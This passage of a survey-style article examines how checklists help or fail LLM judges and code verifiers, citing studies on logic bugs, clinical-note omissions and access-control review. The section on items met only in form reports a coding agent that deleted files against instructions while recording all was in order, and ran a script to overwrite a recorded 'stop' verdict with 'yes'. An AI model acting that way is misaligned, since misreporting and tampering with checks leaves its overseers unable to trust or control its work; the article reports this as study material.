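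In a second test, on 100 summaries, scores from shared lists had correlations of 0.54 to 0.84 with expert ratings, depending on the method and the quality being rated. Correlations were much weaker for authors' replies to peer reviewers, a task without an established checklist. The highest correlation with the reviewers' ratings was 0.27, for lists built from expert-defined aspects. None of these comparisons tested a judge without a list, so they don't measure what the list contributed.

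### Do lists improve a judge's verdicts?

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) did include that comparison. Its judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They chose the better of two responses to an instruction for 885 pairs from the LLMBar collection, and rated 250 single responses from the InFoBench collection from 1 to 5. Both tasks measured how well the judges agreed with people.

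GPT-4o wrote checklists from six prompts: a basic one, one that also told it to consider likely answers, one for shorter lists, one for longer lists, one that told it to criticise and revise its own list, and one from earlier research. The judges worked with no list, with a list for every case, or with a list only for cases where their ten repeated verdicts differed.

| | Choosing between responses | Rating one response |
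|---|---|---|
| Combinations of judge and list type | 48 | 48 |
| Combinations in which selective use made a significant difference | 20 | 0 |
| Judges for which having no list was the worst option | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The 20 significant results came from four of the eight judges, and GPT-4o accounted for six. GPT-4o did best with checklists written to account for likely answers, but it did worse with checklists it had revised itself than with no checklist. Checklists only slightly improved the smaller judges' choices between responses. No single way of writing checklists was best for every judge.

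The two tasks may differ because a checklist cannot make a judge agree with people who disagree among themselves. People agreed with one another on more than 90% of the pairs in LLMBar, but their ratings in InFoBench correlated at only 0.35 on the easier set and 0.52 on the harder one.

To find harmful items, Furuhashi and colleagues then removed items one at a time and recorded how the scores of their smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed. On checklists that had moved this judge away from the human scores, about 40% of the items were harmful, meaning that removing them improved agreement. Most of these harmful items had a small effect. The researchers read 204 of the most harmful items and considered 87% of them perfectly usable. Of the usable items, 77% matched criteria on human-written checklists.

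They conclude that the human ratings are partly to blame, since raters may not apply the criteria that people write down. That is plausible given how little the raters agreed. But a sensible item can also do harm if the judge answers it wrongly or gives it too much weight, and the 7-billion-parameter model, the only one they used to analyse individual items, probably does both.

One of their examples suggests a third cause. The task was to name the programming language of a short piece of code. The checklist required the response to recognise the `printf` function as characteristic of C and the conditional statement as typical of C-style languages. A response of "C" would be correct but would fail both items, because they require reasons that the task didn't require. The judge's score was further from the human score with this checklist than without it. Jin and Chen found that verifiers invented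 similar requirements while reading code, whereas here the checklist's author had written them in beforehand.

These results apply to verifiers only with some care. The judges were comparing and rating responses, not looking for errors. They also gave their own overall verdict after answering the checklist items, so the experiment didn't test a fixed rule for combining the answers, such as requiring every item to pass. The judges without a checklist wrote out their reasoning first, so the checklist was compared with free reasoning, which is harder to beat than a bare yes or no.

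### Twenty-one known logic bugs

The strongest evidence for naming the property to check comes from software with known faults. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that breaks one of a program's invariants, as the missing ownership check does. Such bugs rarely cause a crash or any other failure that automated tools recognise, so a tester has to know the invariant to notice the bug.

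Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes an experiment on 21 logic bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression library zstd and one from Brotli, another compression library. A model received the unrepaired source code and had to submit inputs that exposed the bug. An input counted if the repaired and unrepaired versions responded to it differently. In blind trials the model saw only the code, and in informed trials it also received the invariant.

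The table shows the number of bugs, out of 21, that Claude Mythos 5 exposed in at least one of three runs. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, and symbolic execution uses a tool to work out which inputs lead down each path through the code.

| Method | Code only | Code and invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
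| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 |

In the informed trials of symbolic execution, the model found 13 bugs by reading the source code, but the tool confirmed only two of them.

For code review, providing the invariant raised the detection rate from 52% to 95%. That gain is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 21 bugs. The gain was even larger for informal proofs, perhaps because a proof needs a statement to prove. Without the invariant, the model had to work out what the code was supposed to guarantee before it could show that the code failed to do so.

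A model in the informed trials was like a verifier with a checklist of one item, the right one. Someone could write that item only because the bug was already known. A real checklist for SQLite would need many invariants, nearly all of which would hold, and the experiment doesn't show how often a model would wrongly report that one was broken. Requiring an input that exposes the fault should catch many of these false reports, but the scoring here used a repaired version of the program, which nobody has for an unknown bug.

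The grading also assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning about the invariant, but the model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in a run and could have found one by luck. Luck can't explain much of the difference between the two conditions, though, since the same limit applied to both.

Newer models depend less on being told the rule. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 exposed five and Claude Mythos 5.2 exposed fifteen. Writing down an obvious invariant for Mythos 5.2 may add little, because the model would probably have inferred it. The items worth writing are those the model can't infer from the code and its documentation, such as a promise the shop has made to its customers.

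Some of that improvement could come from memory, because the bugs were public. To check, the researchers asked each model about all 21 bugs without showing it the code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 claimed to recall three, but it was about as likely to claim to remember a bug the researchers had made up. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed later.

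There were nine bugs that no model recognised. Sonnet 4.5 exposed none of them, Opus 4.5 exposed one and Mythos 5.2 exposed five. Mythos 5.2 exposed 56% of these nine and 83% of the other twelve. Memory may have helped with the older bugs, though those might also have been easier. Mythos 5.2 still did much better than the earlier models on the nine unrecognised bugs, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

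The runs also found 316 bugs outside the original set, according to a model that checked the findings and removed duplicates. Developers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A checklist of the 21 invariants would have covered few if any of these. In separate work on current software, code review found a flaw in macOS that could give a local user full control of the machine. Informal proofs found more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs can run safely inside the system's core. The Linux result fits the pattern in the table, since that component exists to enforce a well-known rule.

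The researchers describe "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge. A checklist item gives the verifier a hypothesis, so the person who writes the list has to form it instead.

Even a mathematical proof doesn't remove this dependence. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* explains that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into precise specifications and proved that 239 entry points into the libraries wouldn't fail under stated conditions. A separate program checked the proofs. A proof checked this way is about as reliable as an answer to a checklist item can be, but it covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions it specifies. For example, a proof that the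 refund function never crashes would still be valid if the function sent money to the wrong people.

An informal blog test, Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, found an even wider gap between open and targeted questions. Five models wrote code for ten situations that often cause failures in live systems, then reviewed it, over 3,000 trials. They mentioned the failure in 13% of open reviews and in 100% of reviews where the question pointed to it. One program retried failed requests after fixed delays, so thousands of clients would retry at the same moments and overwhelm the server. The models rarely mentioned this until the question described 1,000 clients calling at once.

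In the most striking case, a program copied a whole database table into memory, but a model's review praised it for not doing so. When a targeted question mentioned 500 million rows, the model calculated that the process would run out of memory within seconds. The test deserves little weight because the targeted questions nearly gave away the answers and all described real failures, so a model that agreed with any suggestion would also have scored 100%. It does illustrate that a model can recognize a fault when asked about it and still leave it out of a review.

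### A defect list in use

Experiments with known bugs show what the right checklist item can help a reviewer find. Abdo and Brom instead audited the use of fixed checklists in ordinary work. In the workflow they studied, the coding agent Claude Code takes each project through six stages, including a decision record, a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. A separate reviewer, also a Claude model, checks the document from each stage against a fixed list of defects for that stage. For each finding, the reviewer must name the relevant list item and grade the finding as blocking, serious or an observation. Claude Code must fix blocking findings before it hands over the document.

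The reviewer's reports survive for four projects, none of which delivered software. Two revised technical books, one compiled a research dossier and one produced Abdo and Brom's own paper. In 111 reviews of 20 documents, the reviewer reported 508 findings: 75 blocking, 163 serious and 270 observations. Its first review raised at least one blocking finding for 15 of the 20 documents. Some blocking findings cited more than one item, so the table has 90 citations.

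| Document | Defect on the list | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Technical claim without proof | 15 |
| Specification | Subjective acceptance criterion | 11 |
| Task list | Test that can't run as written | 9 |
| Specification | Earlier decision not covered | 8 |
| Decision record | Two decisions in one record | 7 |
| All | 16 other items | 40 |

Five checklist items account for more than half of the citations. The list for task files has at least 19 items, and ten of them produced all of its blocking findings.

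Some of this concentration must come from defects in the work itself, since agents and their users often write vague criteria. But the items that produce the most findings are also easy to apply. For example, a reviewer can check whether a claim has a source without knowing whether the claim is true. If an item never produces a finding, the work may not have that defect, or the reviewer may be unable to recognise it. A designer who deletes such items to save time could therefore be removing the checks that the reviewer is worst at.

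The audit had no ground truth (an independent record of the defects in the documents), so nobody can calculate a detection rate from it. Suppose that 60 of the 75 blocking findings were real. The reviewer would have caught 75% of the serious defects of this kind if the documents contained 80 of them, but 25% if they contained 240. The 508 findings would be the same in either case. Abdo and Brom acknowledge this, and they also can't say how many of the findings were false alarms.

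Repeated reviews don't show whether earlier ones missed defects. In three projects, the agent requested 51 reviews beyond the one that the workflow calls for, and 30 of them followed a report with no blocking findings. Six of those 30 reported a blocking finding. The earlier reviews might have missed these defects, or the agent might have introduced them when it revised the documents between reviews.

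Some of the reviewer's findings may be false alarms. The reviewer was instructed to expect no defects most of the time, yet it returned a clean report only 5 times in 111. In nearly half of the surviving prompts, the agent had added its own remarks, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims to have fixed them, which made the reviewer less independent. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, were its only users, and had Claude Code carry out the analysis, so a neutral study might find different proportions.

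### Vague items

A checklist item can cover something relevant and still fail because its wording is too vague to separate good answers from bad ones. For a question about working productively from home, one of the lists in Furuhashi and colleagues' study included the item "Are the suggestions in the response actionable and clear?" Almost any fluent answer passes. A longer list for the same question included an item on whether the response gave guidance on setting goals or prioritising tasks, which a judge can check by looking for that guidance.

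The trouble often starts in the specification. If the shop's third rule were that refunds must be "reasonable", a checklist built from it would repeat the word, and the verifier would have to decide what it meant. Subjective criteria like this were the second most common blocking defect in Abdo and Brom's audit. Checking the specification before writing the list may therefore help more than rewording the items afterwards. Zhou and Tan's library also tests whether a model can enforce an item, and discards the item if it can't.

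A checklist item can also be too precise, as the items about `printf` showed. An item should specify what the work must achieve but not how.

### Items met only in form

Work can meet the wording of a checklist item but defeat its purpose. Suppose the programmer adds a line to the refund function that writes "refund made" to the log, without the amount, the order or the customer. The second item passes because the function now logs every refund, but the log is useless to anyone investigating a theft.

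The verifier's answer can also be a formality. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, each task declares the files it may change. After every block of tasks, the agent in charge compares the changed files with the declared ones and records whether all the changes were declared. If any weren't, it must stop. The agent recorded a problem in 11 of 247 checks, but the check made it stop in only four of those 11.

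When Abdo and Brom read all the records, they found further undeclared changes in checks that the agent had marked "yes". In one project, the agent deleted temporary files without asking, against its instructions, and recorded that everything was in order. In another, it recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to "yes", but the script edited the wrong row and the original verdict stayed in place. Some of the other changes were harmless or had the users' permission. Abdo and Brom decline to count these cases because the boundary is a matter of judgement.

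The arrangement makes this more likely because the same agent does the work, runs the check and interprets the result. Comparing two lists of files takes no judgement, so an ordinary program could do it and halt the work by itself. Abdo and Brom cite a study of scientific software in which limits written only into a prompt did not hold, and one loop ran 67 times despite a limit of 30. A designer can move every mechanical item on a checklist into code and use the model for the rest.

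A check's result can also be correct but cover too little. One check compared files with their state at the start of the round, and allowed changes to any file that an earlier task had declared. When a user edited one of those files online while a task was running, the check missed the change.

### Lists that grow stale

A checklist reflects what its author knew when writing it. If a shop raises its approval limit to $1,000 and nobody updates the checklist, the verifier will reject a function that correctly uses the new limit and approve one that still uses the old limit, citing evidence for both verdicts.

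Models seem unlikely to notice the conflict by themselves. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment in which two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, were given an instruction file that no longer matched the code. Unless another instruction corrected the file, the agents followed it in 90.1% of their choices. A verifier might behave differently from these coding agents, but it has even more reason to treat its checklist as the authority.

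Outdated checklist items are easier to find when each item cites its source. If the approval item cites the shop's refund policy, whoever changes the policy can search for the items that depend on it. A verifier that has the current policy can also report any item that contradicts it.

A list also becomes outdated when new kinds of fault appear and nobody adds them. To address this, the workflow in the audit has the agent propose lessons for a shared memory when a project ends. The users approve or refuse each lesson, and the reviewer consults the memory in later projects. In one case the users approved three of eight proposals. In another, they approved all the proposals at once, including a warning about a file-syncing program that had interfered with the work, and the next project's decision record cited that warning. Refusing proposals is as useful as accepting them, because each new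 item requires another call or another line in the prompt and, under an all-must-pass rule, adds another chance to reject sound work.

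## Why do verifiers overlook what has been left out?

Unless a checklist lists what is missing, the verifier has to think of it unaided. A false statement is easier to catch because it is on the page, where the verifier can test it. To find the missing log in the refund function, the verifier must first suppose that the function should write one, then search for the code that does so.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same difficulty in legal drafting. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether a model invented it. But if the draft leaves out a ruling that controls the case, nothing in it points to the gap, so the lawyer has to redo the research to find the missing ruling.

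Omissions are also common. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve reported software issues. Of the 101 that failed, 76 failed because the code lacked a needed branch, check or piece of implementation. AI scribes draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, and in published audits omissions account for 54% to 86% of their errors. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, found a share of only 23%, but its review panel confirmed just 6.1% of suspected omissions, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. The share therefore depends heavily on what a panel accepts as proof that something is missing.

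### Why no reviewer can certify completeness

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain the asymmetry with a short argument in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*. (They are not the team that tested restaurant recommendations.) Suppose a reviewer can ask whether any item belongs and always gets the right answer. One question is enough to expose an item that is present and shouldn't be.

Suppose two shops have identical refund code. Both require approval, a log and a limit on the amount, but the second also requires an email to the customer. A reviewer who asks only about approval, the log and the limit gets the same answers in both shops. Telling them apart requires thinking to ask about an email, so even judging the first three items perfectly can't establish that the list is complete.

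A reviewer who knew how many obligations there are could tell that one was missing, though not which. A reviewer could also check every possible item if there were few enough. Chen and colleagues point out that the argument applies to people as much as to models. It rules out a guarantee of completeness, but a reviewer may still notice a particular omission.

### Lists with two words missing

To measure the asymmetry, Chen and colleagues gave models 240 lists of synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. Each list came in three versions: one matched WordNet, one had two wrong words added, and one had two correct words removed. The models could add or remove words.

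| Reviewer | Extra words caught | Missing words restored | Words added per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught inserted words six to seven times as often as missing ones. The largest model's ratio was 2.3, but it also added about five times as many words to lists that needed none. Some of those additions may be synonyms that WordNet lacks.

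A second test removed that doubt. GPT-5.1 saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a list of the words that supposedly met the rule. It caught 94% of the extra words and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting those false alarms leaves 30 points for extra words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 points could be due to chance. The subtraction probably understates the model's ability to find missing words, since any addition to a correct list counts as a false alarm, while a hit requires restoring a word the researchers removed. Even so, GPT-5.1 did worse on missing words than on extra ones, although it could see every candidate.

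When one model reviews a checklist that another model wrote, and mostly deletes bad items, it will make the list more accurate without making it more complete.

### Clinical notes with one fact missing

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave each verifier a note of a medical consultation and the full transcript, so any fact missing from the note was in the transcript.

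All 98 clinicians' notes that the researchers audited differed from the transcript in some important way, so they couldn't use the original notes as an answer key. A model listed the facts in each transcript, other models audited the list, and the researchers had the clinician's note repaired to match it. They then made copies of the repaired notes with one error each. The main test used 202 copies with added or altered content and 293 with an omission, from 112 consultations.

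Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. Fox and colleagues therefore sorted the omissions by how much of the fact remained. Nothing remained in 150 notes, a fragment remained in 86, and the fact was still fully stated elsewhere in 57. Two models also graded the severity of each omission. For example, a missing drug allergy is critical, a detail that only makes the record fuller is "supporting", and small talk is "peripheral".

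Eight basic judges covered every combination of three choices: whether to check completeness as well as accuracy, whether to give a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of 10, and whether to judge once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT-family model and answered without reasoning first. Other judges included one that wrote a checklist of about 25 items for each consultation, and one whose handwritten prompt and eight worked examples were devoted to finding omissions.

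The first two columns of results show how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact version of the same note, with ties counting as half, so 50% is chance. The last two show how often the judge flagged a note when it saw that note alone.

| Judge | Ranked correctly: added or altered | Ranked correctly: omission | Flagged: omission | Flagged: intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, once | 88% | 50% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
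| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, once | 79% | 54% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 94% | 63% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Generated checklist | 74% | 65% | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Omission hunter | 75% | 64% | 8.4% | 2.7% |

Asking judges about completeness raised their detection of incomplete notes from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms rose almost as much, so most of the change came from judges being readier to flag any note. None of the eight basic judges could tell incomplete notes from intact ones at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less.

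The best basic judge did a little better on more serious omissions, ranking 68% of critical ones correctly, 59% of supporting ones and 57% of peripheral ones. Whether traces of the omitted fact remained in the note mattered more. The judge ranked 69% of omissions correctly when nothing remained, 61% when a fragment remained, and 53% when the note restated the fact elsewhere.

Rewording the prompt helped in one case, a judge that the researchers' company already used in production. Its prompt included an instruction that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help, but explicitly asking for omissions raised detection from 13.1%, the rate with the line deleted, to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1%. An automated search for better prompts produced no gain that held up on new consultations.

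The choice of model also affects how well a verifier detects omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving a single score for accuracy and completeness, flagged 19.9% of incomplete notes and only 2.1% of intact ones. Its reasoning couldn't be switched off, which may explain part of the improvement. It still ranked only 68% of incomplete notes correctly, compared with 96% of notes with added or altered content.

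Fox and colleagues think an open-ended question about omissions gives a model nothing to examine. They cite AbsenceBench, a test in which models received an original document and an edited copy. The models spotted insertions well, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average for deletions. Marking the gaps with placeholders recovered much of the loss, perhaps because a model's attention needs text to attach to. A verifier can't use this fix, because inserting the placeholders requires already knowing where the gaps are.

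People may not share the verifiers' particular weakness at catching omissions. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That study used a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Listing the facts first

Two methods did better, and both ask whether each specific item is present instead of asking once what is missing. The first is a pipeline of separate calls, starting with one that lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another audits the list and grades each fact's severity, which leaves about 38 facts. The pipeline then checks whether the note contains each fact and flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

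The second method uses a single prompt, written by the automated search, with instructions to list the transcript's facts and check the note for each one. The model did poorly with this prompt until the researchers let it reason before answering, presumably because it otherwise had no room to carry out these steps.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
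| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes flagged when a restatement survived | 0 of 57 | 4 of 57 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The list explains only part of the gain. On a smaller set of notes, a plain judge ranked 57% of omissions correctly. When given the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, it reached 63%, and adding reasoning raised this to 70%. A simpler version of the pipeline, which marked each fact separately as present or absent, reached 79%. As with any checklist, the result also depends on how the answers are combined. At the same 2.1% false-alarm rate, averaging the pipeline's answers caught 7.6% of incomplete notes, while flagging every note with a critical fact marked absent caught 20.6%.

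Both methods fail on a restatement because the fact is still somewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. Whether that counts as an error is debatable, because a doctor who reads the whole note will find the fact, but one who checks only the examination section won't.

The pipeline resembles the process the researchers used to build the test, which could inflate its score. They point out that a cruder method with its own prompts and lists ranked omissions about as well. A doctor also reviewed ten cases where the pipeline and the best basic judge disagreed, without knowing which had given each verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. But he co-wrote the paper, and the researchers' company sells evaluation tools.

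The thresholds did not carry over to 261 notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those that the audit had cleared. If 15% of notes have an omission, about the rate in that audit, fewer than a third of the pipeline's flags would be correct. That estimate may be too low, since some cleared notes probably have omissions that the audit missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the cleared notes.

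### The refund function, starting from the specification

To apply the method to the refund function, the verifier reads the specification without the code and lists its requirements. A verifier that reads the code first may list what the code already does, leaving the same gaps. Separating the specification from the code may not be essential, though, since the single clinical prompt worked with the transcript and the note together.

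The verifier then searches the code for each obligation.

| Obligation | What the code contains | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves any refund over $500 | A call to `manager_approved` | Present |
| The system logs every refund | No call that writes a log | Absent |
| No refund exceeds the amount paid | A comparison with `order.refundable_cents` | Present |

The second row shows the missing log. `payments.pay` might write the log itself, so the verifier should open that code before reporting a missing log, and answer "cannot tell" if it can't see it.

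The first row passes even though the rule is wrong at exactly $500, because a check for presence doesn't test whether the code is right. The clinical pipeline had the same weakness. It correctly ranked only 66% of notes with added or altered content, since an invented fact doesn't remove any listed fact. For each obligation, the verifier therefore also needs to check whether the code does exactly what the rule requires.

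The list can have gaps too. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 when judging whether a single word met a rule, but 0.48 when listing all the words that did. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score for listing from 0.67 to 0.98, so it makes sense to let the verifier reason while it writes the list. Auditing the list also helps. In the clinical study, the audited lists included 646 of 650 facts that people had recorded for the same consultations.

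### When the list is only a guess

A verifier can draw a short, reliable list of requirements from a three-sentence specification, but not from a vague bug report. If it guesses what might be missing, it will raise false alarms. Guo and colleagues tested both cases by deleting one branch from each of 15 working patches (sets of code changes) and asking models to review the result. Naming the missing piece raised GPT-4.1's detection rate from 53% to 100%, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 7% to 100%.

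On 122 real patches, the reviewers instead received an unchecked, organised summary of the changes, the requirements and possible gaps. GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the faulty patches but also rejected 62% of the sound ones. When it saw the results of the official tests, it judged every patch correctly. Real users don't have those tests, and generated tests were a weak substitute. A system that used generated tests, with Llama reviewing the undecided cases, caught 76% of faulty patches but rejected 66% of sound ones.

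Even a good test can miss an omission. One patch was supposed to make a database query reject any value other than true or false. It added a check and a test for this, but still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to true. The patch would pass a checklist item that reads "rejects values that aren't true or false" but fail one that reads "rejects the number 1".

### What the three designs leave out of reach

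Telling a verifier to look for omissions seems to help less than giving it a procedure. In the clinical study, the verifier told to look for omissions caught 8.4% of incomplete notes, about a third of the pipeline's rate at the same level of false alarms. The checklist judge caught far more but flagged half of the intact notes. With a threshold that kept false alarms to 10%, it caught 16%. Fox and colleagues didn't test a red-team judge. A verifier that takes an attacker's viewpoint can notice a missing safeguard, but it has no reason to look for a missing fact or feature that nobody could exploit.

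A verifier that starts from the source can find only omissions of things the source contains. If a doctor never asks about allergies, the transcript has no answer, so a note that leaves allergies out still matches it. Likewise, the verifier doesn't list the missing ownership check because the source doesn't include one.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a model will fill such gaps from its own knowledge. It tested two models as reviewers that used a registry to check whether the clauses cited in an answer were still in force. The researchers deleted some of the registry's links, expecting the reviewers to compensate by reading the clauses themselves. Neither model outperformed a simple lookup in the damaged registry, although some of their other objections may have been valid.

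The verifier can find the ownership fault only if it has a requirement from outside the specification, such as a rule that other payment functions follow or a general principle about who may move a customer's money. A report of "nothing missing" should therefore list the requirements the verifier checked and where each came from. A reader who knows how refunds work could then notice that ownership isn't on the list.

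## What does a security or safety verifier search for?

A red-team instruction can lead a verifier to the refund function's missing ownership check by telling the verifier to work out what someone could make the function do and who would be harmed. A plain verifier instead checks whether the function does what the shop asked for.

One short instruction to look for vulnerabilities helped Java developers find far more of them. The same instruction doesn't specify where a model should look, so designers often add a procedure.

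### An attack on the refund function

The procedure starts from what needs protecting and works towards the code that could harm it.

1. Name what needs protecting. Here that means the customers' money, the shop's money and the record of who received what.
2. Name the people who might attack it and what each can already do. A customer with an ordinary account can request refunds, and a dishonest employee might also be able to approve them.
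3. Find where their input enters. A customer chooses the order number and the amount. The requester's identity should come from the login, because a customer who could choose that too could pose as anyone.
4. Trace each input to the sensitive operations, which are the ones that do harm if the wrong person triggers them. At each one, check whether the code confirms that this person may do this.
5. Try to demonstrate the harm.

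The sensitive operation in the refund function is `payments.pay`. The function runs two tests on the amount before calling it. It also reads `order.refundable_cents`, but never checks that the person receiving the money owns the order. To demonstrate the harm, the verifier sets up two test customers. The first buys something for $30, and the second requests a $30 refund on the first customer's order. If the second customer receives the money, the attack works.

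The verifier should also read the code that calls `refund`. If every caller already checks who owns the order, a customer can't carry out the attack, although someone could still add a caller that doesn't check. An author's description can sway a verifier, so it should read this code even if the author has written in a comment that the check is there.

The same steps lead to a second attack. A customer who paid $900 can request two refunds of $450, and neither needs a manager's approval. The code follows the specification, so comparing the two would reveal nothing wrong. This is a fault only if the shop meant its limit to apply to the whole order rather than to each refund, and only the shop can say which it meant.

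The procedure doesn't lead to the error at exactly $500, because that error doesn't help an attacker. If the code required approval only above $5,000, the same line would be an obvious target. A security verifier is therefore likely to find wrong values that help an attacker and overlook those that only inconvenience honest customers.

### Missing permission checks in real applications

The missing ownership check is an example of what security specialists call broken access control, where a program lets someone see or do something they have no right to. In November 2025, a fault of this kind in OpenReview, which runs peer review for many machine learning conferences, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

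*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains why automatic scanners miss these faults. In an injection attack, text from a user alters a database command. The rule against this is the same in every application, so a scanner can trace user input to the database. But permission rules differ between applications. A page that shows any invoice to any logged-in user is faulty if the company keeps invoices private, but correct if it shares them.

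Anthropic's test with known logic bugs gave the model the invariant, but ABSENTIA has a model infer the invariants from the code. It first lists every route (each address and method through which the application accepts requests) and links each one to the code that handles it. An agent then writes down, one route at a time, what the route should guarantee. For each guarantee, the agent finds the code that enforces it and tries to describe a request that the guarantee forbids but the application would accept. A report must include the request, the relevant lines of code, the conditions for the attack and its effect.

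Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA on 30 publicly disclosed faults in 25 open-source web applications. CodeQL and Semgrep are scanners that search code for known patterns. The undirected agent used the same model as ABSENTIA but was simply asked to audit the whole application.

| System | Faults found | Found, and not reported after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Semgrep | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
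| Undirected agent | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| ABSENTIA | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The undirected agent usually stopped too soon. It could take 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of the 30 runs it declared itself finished. The applications had a median of 220 routes, so it can't have examined most of them closely. Duarte and colleagues separated the effects of their system's parts and found that going route by route accounted for the detection rate. In this experiment, the adversarial step of trying to break each guarantee mainly filtered the findings, cutting the number of reports by a third without losing any detections.

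A second model confirmed only 51% of ABSENTIA's findings, so a maintainer would still spend about half the effort on unconfirmed reports. ABSENTIA missed 11 faults. Three were on routes absent from its list, and for the other eight, an agent read the right route but didn't see the fault. Running the system five times on eight of the smaller cases raised the average detection rate only from 68% to 75%, which suggests that most misses weren't due to chance.

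An agent can search every route and still miss a fault because it hasn't inferred the rule being broken. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested agents on faults in business rules, and 69 of them were not found by any system. The most common obstacle was failing to infer the relevant business or permission rule. In one case, GPT-5.4 reported four real defects but did not recognise that a release was unpublished and that a collaborator shouldn't have had access to it.

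### A general reviewer and a security reviewer

A reviewer can reject dangerous code for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A proposed change let users supply the identifier of a saved run without checking that the run belonged to the current project, so a user could reach another project's data. One reviewer blocked the change because of how it displayed secrets, but fixing the display would not have fixed the access problem.

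The team compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial code reviewer, with PRGuard, a security reviewer they had built. PRGuard gathers code related to a change, proposes possible vulnerabilities, and checks each one against the code in a separate model call. The related code helps show that a missing check is necessary. For example, if the shop's function for cancelling an order checks who owns the order, that is good evidence that the refund function should too.

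In 14 of the 31 changes that both systems reviewed, the fault was a missing guard. Both systems blocked nine of these changes, but CodeRabbit named the real fault in only three cases and PRGuard in nine. This evidence for a specialised reviewer looks weaker when the 31 cases are divided by source. The published totals imply the following counts.

| Source of the changes | CodeRabbit named the fault | PRGuard named the fault |
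|---|---|---|
| Project histories | 12 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| PRGuard's own earlier search | 4 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

PRGuard's overall advantage comes entirely from faults that it had originally found. It used a different model for the comparison, which reduces the bias, but the cases still suited its method. CodeRabbit doesn't disclose its model, so the difference could come from the models as much as from the instructions.

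The false-alarm results are easier to interpret. PRGuard blocked four or five of 50 repaired changes, depending on the model. CodeRabbit reviewed only six of the 50 and blocked none. PRGuard also blocked none of those six when it used the model chosen for the comparison.

### 265 changes that introduced vulnerabilities

Many tests of security review reintroduce a vulnerability by undoing part of its fix, which puts the fault at the centre of what the reviewer reads. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the original changes that introduced the vulnerabilities. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, has 265 cases from nine C, C++ or Rust projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and SQLite. Developers had accepted each change, then fixed the vulnerability between January 2025 and June 2026.

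For most cases, the researchers ran the same attack on three versions of the program. The attack had to fail before the change, succeed after it, and fail again after they added the repair. Automated checks settled 217 cases, and people settled the other 48.

Eight models reviewed each change, with access to the rest of the code and the author's note but not to the project's later history. All were told to look for security faults. The main prompt directed them to start with the changed functions, follow the calls into and out of them, and report each failure's impact and a path to it. It didn't require a working attack.

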